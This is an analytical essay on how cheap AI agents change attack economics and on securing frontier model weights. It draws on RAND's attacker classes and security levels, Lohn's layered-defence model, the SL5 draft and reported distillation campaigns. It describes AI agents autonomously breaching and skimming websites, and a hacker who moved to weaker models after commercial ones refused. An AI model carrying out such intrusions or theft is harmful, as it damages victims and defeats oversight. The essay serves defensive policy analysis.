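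The campaigns that came to light in 2026 were much larger. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, watched a Chinese-speaking hacker use AI agents to attack online shops in four countries. An agent is a program that uses a model to plan and carry out many steps without a person directing each one. The hacker's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. NDTV's *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*, a Reuters report from October, says the agents tried more than 1,200 sites and got into more than 100, at a total cost of about $5,000.

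That is about $4 per site they tried and $50 per success. A successful break-in usually took around 23 hours of probing. Klara would have cost $7.25 for the first hour at the minimum wage.

The hacker may not have gained much. Reuters couldn't establish how much data the agents took. Among the victims, the household appliance maker SharkNinja said its site held only product support information, and the tractor maker Deere had no sign that anyone had reached sensitive data. The engine maker Cummins was investigating a possible attack on a site run by an outside supplier.

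Another campaign was certainly profitable for someone. The security company Gambit found that a hacker's AI agents had planted code for stealing card details on at least 119 websites, and that the hacker had obtained more than 600,000 valid card numbers from two companies. Origo's *AI-támadás* (2026) reports Gambit's estimate that the AI cost $12,000 to $18,000 in total, or two to three cents a card. Reports differ on the number of victims. Mediafax's *Un hacker a spart peste 100 de site-uri folosind inteligența artificială* gives 25 companies, while Origo also reports at least 27 organisations in one five-day period. These figures may count different things, since one company can own several websites.

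Examining a target cost this hacker $25.46 on average. Herley's thief needed a sign of who was worth attacking because he couldn't afford to attack everyone. Suppose a worthwhile victim brings in $10,000. If a person charges $2,000 to examine a website, the thief needs one site in five to be worthwhile just to break even. At $25.46, he needs only about one in 400. He hardly needs to choose his targets any more, because he can try them all and keep the two that turn out to have 600,000 cards.

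On 13 November 2026, the FBI warned about ARTEX, a free tool that connects AI agents to the user's choice of model. Some attackers using it gained privileged access less than three hours after picking a target. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, the tool lets small groups run several campaigns at once and is particularly good at finding overlooked systems, such as supplier portals and old services. This is close to what Carlini and colleagues predicted for unpopular software.

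The warning's figure of more than 2,250 customer systems counts those that attackers tried to sign in to after breaking into a backup service, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks*. They didn't necessarily get in, although Infosecurity Magazine writes that the break-in "enabled access to" that many systems. Amazon recorded ARTEX agents attacking its decoy systems but couldn't verify what the agents claimed to have achieved elsewhere.

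The security company Acronis traced attacks on hundreds of organisations in 11 countries to one person using 12 AI agents. Cybernews' *Single hacker uses 12 AI agents to launch global cyberattacks* reports that the agents identified 489 targets across 45 universities in Thailand and took data from three of them. Commercial models repeatedly refused to help with the attacks, so the hacker had to use weaker ones.

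Security companies sell protection, so they have a reason to make such cases sound impressive. But the known cases may be a small part of the total. Anthropic noticed the spies of 2025 only because they were using its platform, as CNAS's *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They're Happening* (2026) points out. Fagerland and Acronis both found hackers who had left their servers exposed to the internet. More careful hackers would be missing from these figures.

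### Lohn's case for a few more layers

If attackers can make a million times as many attempts, it seems that defenders need to be a million times better. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University thinks they don't. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, considers a company with n layers of defence, such as passwords, firewalls and limits on which files each employee may open. Each layer fails against a given attempt with probability p. If the layers fail independently, an attempt gets through all of them with probability pⁿ. The chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

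L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)^N

When L is small, the number of attempts that the company can face before its risk reaches L is about

N ≈ L/pⁿ

Each new layer divides pⁿ by the same factor, so N grows exponentially as the company adds layers.

If a company has ten layers of defence that each fail 43 percent of the time, an attempt gets through all ten about once in 4,600 tries. The risk that at least one of five attempts succeeds is then about one in a thousand. If AI lets attackers make five million attempts, the company would need 17 more such layers to keep the same risk, or it could improve its existing ten until each fails only 11 percent of the time.

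This is a serious answer to Carlini and colleagues because it means cheap attacks won't necessarily overwhelm a defender with an ordinary budget. A company can't add layers forever, as Lohn acknowledges, because each one costs money and gets in the way of people's work, but it may be able to afford a few more.

### When the layers fail together

The answer holds only if the layers fail independently, and in real networks they often don't. The router fault in AISI's test let the models skip a whole stage of the attack. The intruder who used a business partner's credentials at Lockheed Martin got past the password and the login token together. If 27 security products all rely on the same administrator's password, they provide closer to one layer of protection than 27.

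Suppose one attempt in 100,000 finds a weakness of this kind and bypasses every layer. The chance that an attempt succeeds can never fall below one in 100,000, however many layers the company adds. To keep its overall risk at one in a thousand, the company can face only about 100 attempts. With 27 independent layers, it could have faced nearly eight million.

Lohn himself examines another problem, which is that attackers may learn. Suppose that once an attacker has got past a layer, he can always do it again. He then has to beat the layers one at a time instead of all at once, and on average he fails only

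n(1 − p)/p

times before he is through. The table shows the average number of failures before an attacker gets in, when each layer fails 43 percent of the time.

| Layers | Independent layers | One attempt in 100,000 bypasses them all | The attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4,600 | 4,400 | 13 |
| 20 | 21 million | 100,000 | 27 |
| 30 | 99 billion | 100,000 | 40 |

Against an attacker who learns, tripling the number of layers only triples the work. Agents that spend 23 hours probing one website and use what they learn are probably closer to the last column than the first. Lohn had published a more pessimistic article in December 2025. CSET's *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025) summarises it as a warning that layered defences break down against adaptive attackers on a large scale. The last column shows how that could happen.

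The layers are still useful if they give the company time to notice the attack. If each failed attempt has a 5 percent chance of exposing the attacker, he gets through ten of these poor layers unnoticed about half the time. Better layers give the company many more chances to catch him. In Lohn's example, 100,000 separate attackers each face 15 layers that take about 20 attempts apiece to beat, with the same 5 percent chance of detection at each failure. The risk that any of them gets in unnoticed is below 5 percent. That risk falls to about one in 100 million if the chance of detection is 10 percent, but an unnoticed break-in is practically certain if the chance is 2.5 percent.

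So companies have to rely heavily on detection, and the evidence on how well it works is mixed. Astra's poor score for evasion is encouraging, and the FBI says that ARTEX produces noisy traffic that may set off alerts. But Lohn assumes that a company removes an attacker as soon as it detects him and repairs all the damage. If an alert arrives at midnight and nobody reads it until nine, an attacker who needs three hours will already have finished. A small firm can buy more security products fairly easily, but it may struggle to pay someone to monitor them all night.

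### Opportunists who no longer have to choose

Most ordinary companies still face opportunists. Fagerland's hacker apparently had nothing against Deere and would have been content with other websites. But the agents gave each site the kind of attention that used to suggest a targeted attack. When they found no weakness in one big company's main application, they searched for other systems connected with the company, found a control panel, and after hours of trial and error reported that they had got in. A human opportunist would probably have moved on much sooner, because his time is limited.

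An attacker with cheap AI agents is no longer limited by working hours. He can attack everyone worth attacking, so a weaker neighbour no longer draws him away from you. Ordinary firms lose the most protection because they relied most on having weaker neighbours. In the earlier example, an ordinary firm would have to make an attack cost $50,000 instead of just over $20,000, while the firm with the $10 million asset would hardly be affected.

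A system now has to be secure enough in absolute terms to withstand an attacker who will spend only a modest amount. Drew Breunig, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that to harden a system, you have to spend more on finding its flaws than attackers will spend on exploiting them. This is less daunting for popular software, because the maker can fix a flaw once for millions of users. Small programs often have nobody to fix their flaws. When Carlini and colleagues reported the flaws they had found in browser add-ons, only one developer replied.

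Attackers still have few ways to turn a break-in into money. The reported thefts are mostly of familiar goods, such as card numbers, personal records and passwords, and none of the campaigns described here involved blackmail tailored to each victim. So the evidence supports Carlini and colleagues' claim that breaking in has become cheap, but not yet their claim about what attackers do afterwards. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* likewise argues that the fear of autonomous attacks is misplaced and that the urgent problem is AI making existing methods faster. Because extortion still takes up a hacker's own time, many companies may avoid it even after he has broken into their networks.

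AI should also help attackers who are after one particular victim. The FBI says ARTEX lets users with very little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks. The neighbour who spent weeks cracking a family's Wi-Fi password might now be able to hand that work to an agent. There is no good count of such cases. AI doesn't increase the number of people with a grudge, but lack of skill used to hold many of them back, and it will do so less as the tools improve.

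Ordinary precautions still stop a lot of these attacks. Fagerland's hacker had so far failed at about eleven of every twelve sites, but trying them again with a better model would cost only about another $4 per site. Haigh advises companies to take services off the internet if they don't need to be there, disconnect old systems that nobody can patch or monitor, and watch continuously for intruders. He admits none of this is new, but he now wants companies to deal with flaws within hours, when days used to be acceptable.

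## How much protection frontier AI models would need

Opportunists attack AI developers as they attack everyone else, so developers need the ordinary precautions. But a developer also owns the weights of its models, and an attacker who wants those can't get them by breaking into an unrelated company with weaker security.

### Why anyone would steal the weights

Training a frontier model, one at least as capable as the best existing models, takes enormous amounts of computing power and data and many improvements in technique. The weights hold the result in one set of files. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American policy research organisation RAND, cites estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

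A thief who has the weights pays only for the computers to run the model, about $1 for every 150,000 words by RAND's figures. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, or how its parts fit together, but may be able to work that out from the weights.

A developer can't undo the theft of a model, and may not notice it, because the developer still has its own copy. Customers who use the model over the internet have to go through the developer's filters, and the developer can cut them off. A thief can run the stolen copy without restrictions or monitoring, and can copy it again for others.

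A thief stops making a profit once an attack costs more than pV, his chance of success multiplied by what the asset is worth to him. If he has an even chance of stealing a model that would have cost him $78 million to train, the developer has to make the attack cost more than $39 million or his whole budget, whichever is smaller. Training cost is only a rough guide to V, though. Someone who can't buy enough chips to train a model might value a stolen one at far more than it cost to train, while an old model may be worth very little if anyone can download a better one.

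According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), the data centres used to train frontier models contain an unprecedented concentration of value, and their owners should expect highly motivated states and sophisticated insiders to target it.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them from frontier AI companies, and sorted attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. The figures below are rough upper limits for a single operation.

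| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable hacker | Weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Months | $1 million | Criminal gangs, industrial spies |
| OC4 | 100, including spies and burglars | A year | $10 million | State-sponsored groups, intelligence agencies |
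| OC5 | 1,000, with methods years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities |

OC3 also includes insiders, such as a senior researcher with a grudge. They have much less money and skill than a criminal gang but start with access to the company's systems. RAND put the two in the same category because stopping either takes about the same investment.

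Bellovin's chart had one axis for skill and another for focus, whereas RAND's scale combines the two. A capable gang counts as OC2 when it attacks at random or has little interest in the particular victim, and as OC3 when it puts ten people on one company for months. An intelligence agency moves from OC4 to OC5 when it makes a target a top priority. RAND thinks the leading states can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5.

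RAND then listed 38 ways to gain access to the weights. Many are familiar, such as exploiting outdated software, tricking employees out of their passwords and finding a badly protected spare copy. Others would be unusual at an ordinary company. An attacker might bribe or blackmail an engineer, get an agent hired, pick up faint signals from electronic equipment, or leave behind a $180 USB cable that gives him remote control of any device it's plugged into. The list also includes armed break-ins and military takeover. RAND found evidence that attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods somewhere.

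The experts rated from 1 to 5 how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method against an average technology company. Eight methods got the lowest score for OC1 to OC3 but a higher score for states. A company that has only dealt with criminals may have no defence against those eight.

Florêncio and Herley found that the weakest link matters when an attacker is after a single victim, and RAND's list shows how many links there are. Better software doesn't make up for a guard who takes bribes. A state may also spend much less on an attack than its victim expects. If an unknown flaw in a web browser costs $500,000 to find, an intelligence agency unwilling to spend that much on one company may still be able to use the flaw, because it found it years ago for other operations. Using it again costs the agency little money, and the main risk is that somebody discovers it.

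### Five levels of security

RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, match the five classes of attacker, OC1 to OC5. A system is at SL3, for example, if it can probably stop an OC3 operation. The levels measure absolute security, even at the bottom, where most of the attackers are opportunists. None of the definitions depends on how well other developers protect their models, so a developer could have the best security in the industry and still be at SL2.

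RAND started from the experts' ratings to decide which precautions belonged at each level. If a method of attack scored above 1 for OC3 but not for OC2, the precautions against it went into SL3. Each level also includes everything in the levels below it. The table lists some of the precautions a developer has to add at each level.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent layers of defence | Two | Four | Eight |
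| Access to the weights | Only through software that makes copying difficult | Hardware limits how fast data can leave | No outside network connection, except for models in production |
| People | A programme to detect disloyal insiders | Integrity tests for staff, vetting of investors | Supervision of everyone who enters, personal protection for executives |
| Suppliers | Security that matches the developer's own | Audits of the code in all hardware | Only in-house or extremely reliable suppliers |

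At SL3 the developer mainly tries to reduce the number of people and programs that can reach the weights. An engineer can use the model without being able to copy them. At SL5 the developer also has to assume that the attacker knows of flaws nobody else has found, perhaps in the security products themselves, so it needs many layers of protection. If each layer failed half the time, two independent layers would stop 75 percent of attempts and eight would stop 99.6 percent. As with Lohn's layers, these figures are much worse if one weakness gets the attacker through several layers at once.

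SL5 also prohibits engineers from plugging in an outside device to find the fault when an important system fails, even if customers are waiting.

RAND says systems at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop the attackers they are designed for, but it says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of its attackers. In 2024 it considered SL5 "currently not possible" and thought developers would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

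### Building for 2028

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the group's first draft, has 43 controls and concentrates on whatever takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and trained staff.

Defending against an OC5 attacker makes sense only if someone would spend $1 billion on an attack. With an even chance of success, that pays only if the weights are worth more than $2 billion to the attacker, over ten times what Gemini Ultra cost to train. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a developer close to automating AI research. Its best model could help build a better one, which could help build the next. A state might easily value such a model at more than $2 billion, or want to stop a rival from having it.

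Under the draft, the developer does all its work on these models on a network with no connection to the outside world. Inside this network are "weight enclaves", even more isolated areas for the machines that handle the weights. Programmers have to write and test code elsewhere, then have it approved and cryptographically signed before it can run in an enclave. The rooms have no windows unless safety rules require them, and no wireless devices. Nobody may be in the rooms alone, and anyone without the highest clearance needs an escort the whole time.

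The hardware in an enclave also limits how fast data can leave. To steal the weights over the network, a thief needs at least

t = S/R

where S is the size of the weights and R is the highest rate at which data can get out. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes, and the model has to write for 1,000 people at once, at 50 words a second each and six bytes a word. The enclave must then let out 300 kilobytes a second. A thief who used all of that capacity would need 77 days. With a limit of 10 kilobytes a second he would need over six years, but the model could write for only 33 people at a time.

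Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size would cut the attacker's time in the first case from 77 days to 19. If the developer has a 5 percent chance of catching him each day, he would go unnoticed for 77 days in only about one of 50 attempts. Defenders at Lockheed Martin caught an intruder at this stage, while he was trying to take data out. Limiting transfer speed gives defenders more time to catch an intruder, and it slows him down even if they notice nothing.

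RAND's experts had argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to legitimate use. The example suggests that a lot depends on how the model is used, since one that helps a few hundred researchers needs to send out much less text than a public chatbot. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if the weights are much larger than the output the developer needs. It also doesn't prevent someone from stealing a drive that contains the weights.

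Drives would become more important, because the draft forbids direct network links between enclaves at different sites. To train one model in several data centres, a developer has to keep combining the results from all of them. Under the draft, it might have to do this by sending encrypted drives between sites, perhaps once a day. Thiergart and colleagues call this idea speculative and say that training across several sites may not be feasible under their rules.

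They also acknowledge other gaps. AI chips need security features that take years to design, and the current chips the draft cites as examples fall short. The protections in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, depend partly on a separate processor, and commercial designs generally aren't built to withstand physical attacks on the chip. Nobody knows how to detect reliably whether a skilled attacker has hidden something harmful in training data. Private companies also can't vet their staff as thoroughly as a government can, so developers may need the state's help to keep out spies.

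The Task Force wants developers to prepare for SL5 now and be able to switch it on within six months of deciding to. This would spare them years of inconvenience, but they would have to recognise early enough that a model would need it, because SL5 can't protect a model whose weights a spy copied before it was switched on.

### Protecting a model that people use

An isolated network suits a model that a developer uses mainly for its own research, but a model that millions of customers use over the internet is much harder to isolate. In 2024 RAND exempted models in production from complete isolation and called for more research on how to protect them.

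RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a data centre that runs finished models, which is called inference, but does not train them. Data diodes, which let information through in only one direction, separate its parts, and engineers use mathematical proofs to check the most sensitive components. RAND says developers could build such a centre today with proven technology and reach SL5.

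This task is much narrower than the one RAND considered two years earlier, so the two conclusions don't conflict. The centre has limited connectivity, its software stays fixed, and few people can get in. RAND accepts that these restrictions make it unsuitable for general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency services and trial projects. The centre is still a design, and RAND's next step is to develop it in detail and make prototypes. A ministry might be able to run a model at SL5 fairly soon, but the design doesn't show how to protect a popular chatbot or the research that produced it.

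Government guidance on these data centres is at an early stage too. NIST, the American standards agency, released a draft of its *AI Data Center Security Analysis* in July 2026. The draft compares AI data centres with older kinds of supercomputer to find security gaps.

### Ideas are harder to lock up

A developer can protect its weights perfectly and still lose the knowledge it used to make them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), another RAND report, applies the same five classes of attacker to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge behind a frontier model. These insights are in code, documents and people's heads.

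Between 2012 and 2023, better techniques halved the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models about every eight months, which is nearly a threefold improvement each year. Suppose a rival is a year behind and would need $300 million worth of computing to match a certain model. A year's worth of stolen insights would cut that to about $100 million, and the rival could use them again for its next model. It would still need chips, data and engineers to train a model, whereas stolen weights are useful straight away, even to somebody who couldn't train one.

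Insights are also easier to steal, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways of doing it. Six are new to the list, including getting an employee to talk, reading an employee's screen over their shoulder and approaching former employees. Limiting how fast data can leave doesn't protect a secret short enough to explain in conversation. The experts thought that even amateurs could exploit some weaknesses, such as exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees.

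The main defence is to divide up the knowledge so that nobody has all of it. At the second of the five levels, the company tells only the teams that need to know. At the fifth, nobody may work from home or belong to more than one of the most secret groups, the company restricts travel, and some staff may have to live on site. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recognise that this is especially hard on AI researchers, who often need to combine ideas from different areas. The experts who wanted strict security and those who worried about its cost mostly agreed that it would cost a lot and that it was needed against states, but they disagreed about whether it was worth it.

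A company can choose different levels for its weights and its insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that it might reasonably choose the fourth level for its weights and the second for its insights if it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. But attackers could change targets once the weights become hard to steal. A state that wants to catch up in AI may then go after the company's researchers, much as an attacker who can't fool a careful executive may try his assistant.

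### What developers have promised to stop

Several developers have published policies that tie a model's protection to how dangerous it is. RAND noted in 2024 that these policies often named the attackers a model should be safe from but didn't yet include concrete security plans.

How much protection a model needs depends heavily on which attackers it must withstand. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic promised that the first models it considered seriously dangerous would have strong protection against criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and states that used broad, untargeted methods. The promise did not cover states that specifically targeted Anthropic. The company's reason was that tests should confirm that the model would add little to the harm those states could already do. This argument is reasonable for weapons but weaker for theft in general, because a state might also want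 the model for its own industry or to save the cost of training one.

Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework used RAND's scale and recommended levels from SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model could do. SL4, the level for the most serious cases, is meant to stop states' ordinary operations but not their top-priority ones. Developers revise these policies often, so their current commitments may differ from those of 2024 and 2025.

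A promise also differs from what a company has built. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that most frontier developers might already have the measures for the lower levels, but they didn't inspect any developer's security. Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, which suggests that both companies take attacks by states seriously but doesn't commit either to adopting the standard.

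### Can anyone keep a file from a state?

Some experts think trying to protect model weights from the most capable states is futile. A developer has to use the weights every day, so it can't lock them away. Spies have years to find a way in and need to copy the file only once. RAND lists organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered serious breaches, including American intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft.

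Some of RAND's experts thought the measures in SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They agreed much more closely about amateurs and criminals than about states. This isn't surprising, since many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. The public record of both successful and failed thefts is therefore incomplete.

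A developer can set itself a security goal that it might achieve, such as a 90 percent chance of keeping the weights secure for two years, even though the pessimists are probably right that it can't keep a file safe from every state forever. To meet that goal, it can accept a risk of about 5 percent a year, assuming the risk is the same each year and independent from year to year. If three states are trying separately, it can accept only about 1.7 percent a year from each. Thiergart and colleagues take this approach when they set the limit on outgoing data, which only has to make theft infeasible "within acceptable time scales".

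RAND's security levels don't specify a probability of stopping an attack or the period it covers. RAND rated protection against single operations and warned that the total risk is higher if there are many. Suppose "likely" means that a system at SL4 stops nine OC4 operations out of ten. If a state tries ten times, the system has a 35 percent chance of stopping them all. A leading state can afford ten OC4 operations in a year, so a developer that claims SL4 should also say how many attempts it expects its system to withstand.

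Making theft harder can help even if a top-priority operation would succeed. A state that can't get the weights with one of its hundred ordinary operations has to use one of its few OC5 operations, and give up something else it badly wants, perhaps the plans of a rival's submarines. This is a kind of relative security that depends on how much the state wants the weights compared with other secrets, so it won't protect a developer whose model is the state's top priority.

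The value of a delay depends on why the developer wants to keep the weights secret. If it is trying to stay ahead of competitors, two years may be enough, because by then it will probably have a better model than the one the thief gets. A model that could help somebody make a biological weapon will still be able to do so in two years, so the delay helps only if other people use it to prepare, for example by stockpiling vaccines.

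## Are AI developers interchangeable to an attacker?

A thief who wants a frontier model can't get one from a bank, but he may be able to get one from any of several AI developers. If any model near the frontier will do, he is an opportunist with very few possible victims, and a developer gets some protection from being harder to rob than its competitors.

Some attackers would want a particular company's model. A spy might want the weights of the chatbot a foreign ministry uses, so that he can look for inputs that make it give bad advice. A former employee with a grudge would want to rob his old employer, not a competitor. But a state that wants to catch up in AI, or a gang that wants a model without safeguards, could probably use any of several companies' models.

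### Safe companies and an unsafe public

Suppose three developers each have a model worth $200 million to a thief. He has time for only one attempt, and it would have a 50% chance of success at any of them. An attack would cost him $5 million at a careless developer, $20 million at an average one and $60 million at a careful one. His expected profit is therefore $95 million, $80 million or $40 million respectively, so he robs the careless developer.

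The careful developer is safe, and would have been safe as long as attacking it cost more than $5 million. Without the other two developers, it would have had to make an attack cost $100 million.

The public gets much less out of this. If the worry is that somebody will use a stolen model to build a weapon, it makes no difference whose model it was. The public is only as safe as the cheapest successful theft is expensive:

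public protection = min(c₁, c₂, … , cₙ)

where each c is the cost of attacking one of the n developers. In the example it is $5 million. If the careful developer doubles its cost to $120 million, the public gains nothing. If the careless developer raises its cost to $30 million, the thief robs the average one instead, and the public's protection goes up to $20 million. Theft stops being profitable only when all three cost more than $100 million to attack.

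A state has the resources to attack every developer. Suppose it targets five, four of which each have a 1 percent chance of having their weights stolen in a given year, while the fifth has a 40 percent chance. The chance that the state gets at least one model is 42 percent. Making the four safer developers impossible to breach would reduce that only to 40 percent, whereas cutting the fifth developer's risk to 10 percent would reduce it to 14 percent.

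This is an inference from the argument about neighbours, and no study of how thieves choose between AI developers supports it. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) makes a similar point. It asks whether Western countries should merge their efforts to build AI as capable as people into a single project, and notes that having several projects means more security systems that could fail. A merger would remove the weakest developer but leave thieves with only one target, which they might attack sooner and with more resources. Forethought expects that the model weights would be harder to steal but that more effort would go into stealing them, and can't tell which effect would be larger. It thinks a merger would do more to stop minor thieves than to stop China, which has the means and a strong motive.

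How far a theft spreads a capability depends on what the thief does with the stolen model. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, considers it unlikely that a state would publish the model, because it would be embarrassed if other countries found out about the theft. A state might sell the model to other governments, though, and activists who think all models should be free might put a stolen model on the internet. If a state keeps the model to itself, only one more government gains the capability, but it may be the government people were most worried about.

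### How often the lead changes hands

Developers are good substitutes for one another only if their models are about equally capable. The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of more than 50 tests into a single index of AI capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models held the lead, for a median of about seven weeks each.

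This count exaggerates how often the lead moved between companies, because it includes times when a developer replaced its own model in the lead, as OpenAI did when o1 overtook o1-mini in December 2024. It also includes changes too small to be statistically meaningful. Epoch AI's scores for spring 2026, which newer models have since passed, show how close the companies were.

| Model | Developer | Weights | Score |
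|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | Closed | 159.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | Closed | 156.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | Closed | 156.2 |
| Muse Spark | Meta | Closed | 155.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | Open | 151.6 |

The four closed models are within about four points of each other, and their margins of error overlap. A thief who wanted a generally capable model could have taken any of them and given up very little by not taking another. So being more secure than other AI developers probably does protect a developer, at least against attackers who want general ability.

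It would be risky for a developer to rely on thieves preferring a competitor's model. A company that thieves ignore because its model is second-rate may have the best model two months later, but the strongest kinds of security take years to build. A stolen model also goes out of date within months, so a thief who robbed a competitor last year may come back for a newer one.

### Why steal what you can nearly get for free?

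Anybody can download the last model in the table. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, its researchers took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the leading model hadn't been clearly better.

Their standard for catching up is generous, because the open-weight model only has to beat the old leader in 5 percent of simulated reruns of the data. If it has to score higher outright, the lag is six months. The true gap may be larger still, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their makers tune them to the public ones, and closed developers don't always release their best models.

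A free model limits what a thief can gain, because his stolen model is better than the free one only until the free one catches up. Suppose that having the better model is worth v a month to him, that free models are L months behind, and that he gets the weights d months after the model's release. Then

gain = v × (L − d)

If v is $50 million a month and the lag is four months, stealing the weights on the day of release is worth $200 million. Stealing them two months later is worth half as much. If free models were a year behind, a theft on the day of release would be worth $600 million. A criminal who could make an extra $100,000 a month with the better model would gain only $400,000 at a four-month lag. He would have to pay for the break-in and the computers out of that, so he would usually do better to download the free model.

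Banerjee similarly argues that stolen weights should sell for much less if an open-weight model is only a couple of months behind, though other states might otherwise pay $100 million or more for them. He also doesn't think a thief could make money by selling public access to the model, because the original developer has more chips and could charge less.

An average over many abilities can mislead a developer whose model is unusually good at one thing. Open-weight models seem to be further behind at hacking than they are on average. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best of them, the Chinese model GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in October 2026. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged the previous version, GLM-5.2, "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models".

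AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones depended on the length of the task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short exercises as a Claude model from February, but in the simulated company network it got only as far as a Claude model from November 2025. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will match the big jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April. If open-weight models take much longer than usual to catch up, stolen weights will keep their value for longer.

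However, criminals can already do a lot of harm with free models, without having to steal one. Browser makers sometimes publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, a free model, could turn such fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks, at about $1,000 each.

### When a few months are worth a state's effort

An intelligence agency might gain a lot from having the best hacking model for four months. It could use the model to break into a rival's networks through flaws nobody else had found, and leave itself ways back in that would still work after everyone had a similar model.

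A state that wants to build its own frontier models has a different reason to steal one, which is to catch up. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Stealing the latest American model would close the gap for one generation. Banerjee thinks weights reveal little about how a developer made them, apart from the architecture, so the theft might not help much with the next generation.

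A thief gains much more from an unreleased model than from a released one if the unreleased model speeds up AI research. Suppose that it makes research five times as fast, and that free models will offer the same help in four months. In those four months, the thief can do work that would otherwise have taken him 20, so he gains 16 months. This is the most he could gain under these assumptions, because experiments need chips as well as ideas, and stealing a model doesn't give him any chips.

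A thief who steals an unreleased model also has longer before a free one catches up. If the developer uses the model internally for three months before release, and the thief steals it at the start of that period, d is minus three and he has seven months instead of four. Probably only a few companies have such a model at any time, and perhaps only one does. A state that wants it therefore has few substitutes or none, so being safer than its neighbours protects a developer least when losing its model would be most dangerous.

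### What thieves have taken so far

In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. According to prosecutors, he had copied confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres to a personal account while secretly working with technology companies in China. The files covered how to build and run the machines that train models, which is closer to algorithmic insights than to weights.

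Ding doesn't fit neatly into either class of attacker. Other companies had similar secrets, and he might have been just as willing to take theirs, but he worked at Google. An insider can steal only from the company that gave him access. Weaker security at a competitor therefore doesn't protect his employer from him, even if he doesn't care whose secrets he gets.

The largest publicly described case of copying from a frontier model involved distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, rather than a break-in. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with Claude through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which might not look unusual for a busy programmer.

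MiniMax was responsible for most of the traffic. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek mostly sought examples of reasoning, while the other two concentrated on programming and the use of software tools.

These accusations and figures come from a company that competes with all three. How much of this counts as theft is also debatable. Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins, and Anthropic itself calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method that developers routinely apply to their own models. Anthropic complains that these companies broke its terms of service and got round its ban on users in certain regions.

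The three companies seem to have chosen Claude deliberately. Two of them wanted programming examples, and Claude was well known for programming. All three make open-weight models and could have used one another's for free. If Anthropic is right, they went to the trouble of using thousands of fake accounts, so the lead of a few months must have mattered to them.

But nothing suggests that only Claude would have worked. A developer trying to copy a model can query several companies' models at once and combine the answers, and if one company blocks its accounts, it can send more queries to another. Blocking distillation is therefore a clear case of relative security among AI developers. A company that does it well protects its own model, but the copier may lose very little.

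Neither Ding's case nor the distillation campaigns involved the theft of a frontier model's weights. Someone could have stolen weights without the public knowing, because a state that did so would have good reason to keep quiet and the developer might never notice.

### If you can copy a model by asking it questions

A rival can use distillation to get part of what he would gain by stealing the weights, at a much lower price. At ten cents each, the 16 million exchanges would have cost $1.6 million, compared with the $78 million that RAND cites for training GPT-4. The rival also has to pay to train his own model, but he avoids the risk of breaking into a company.

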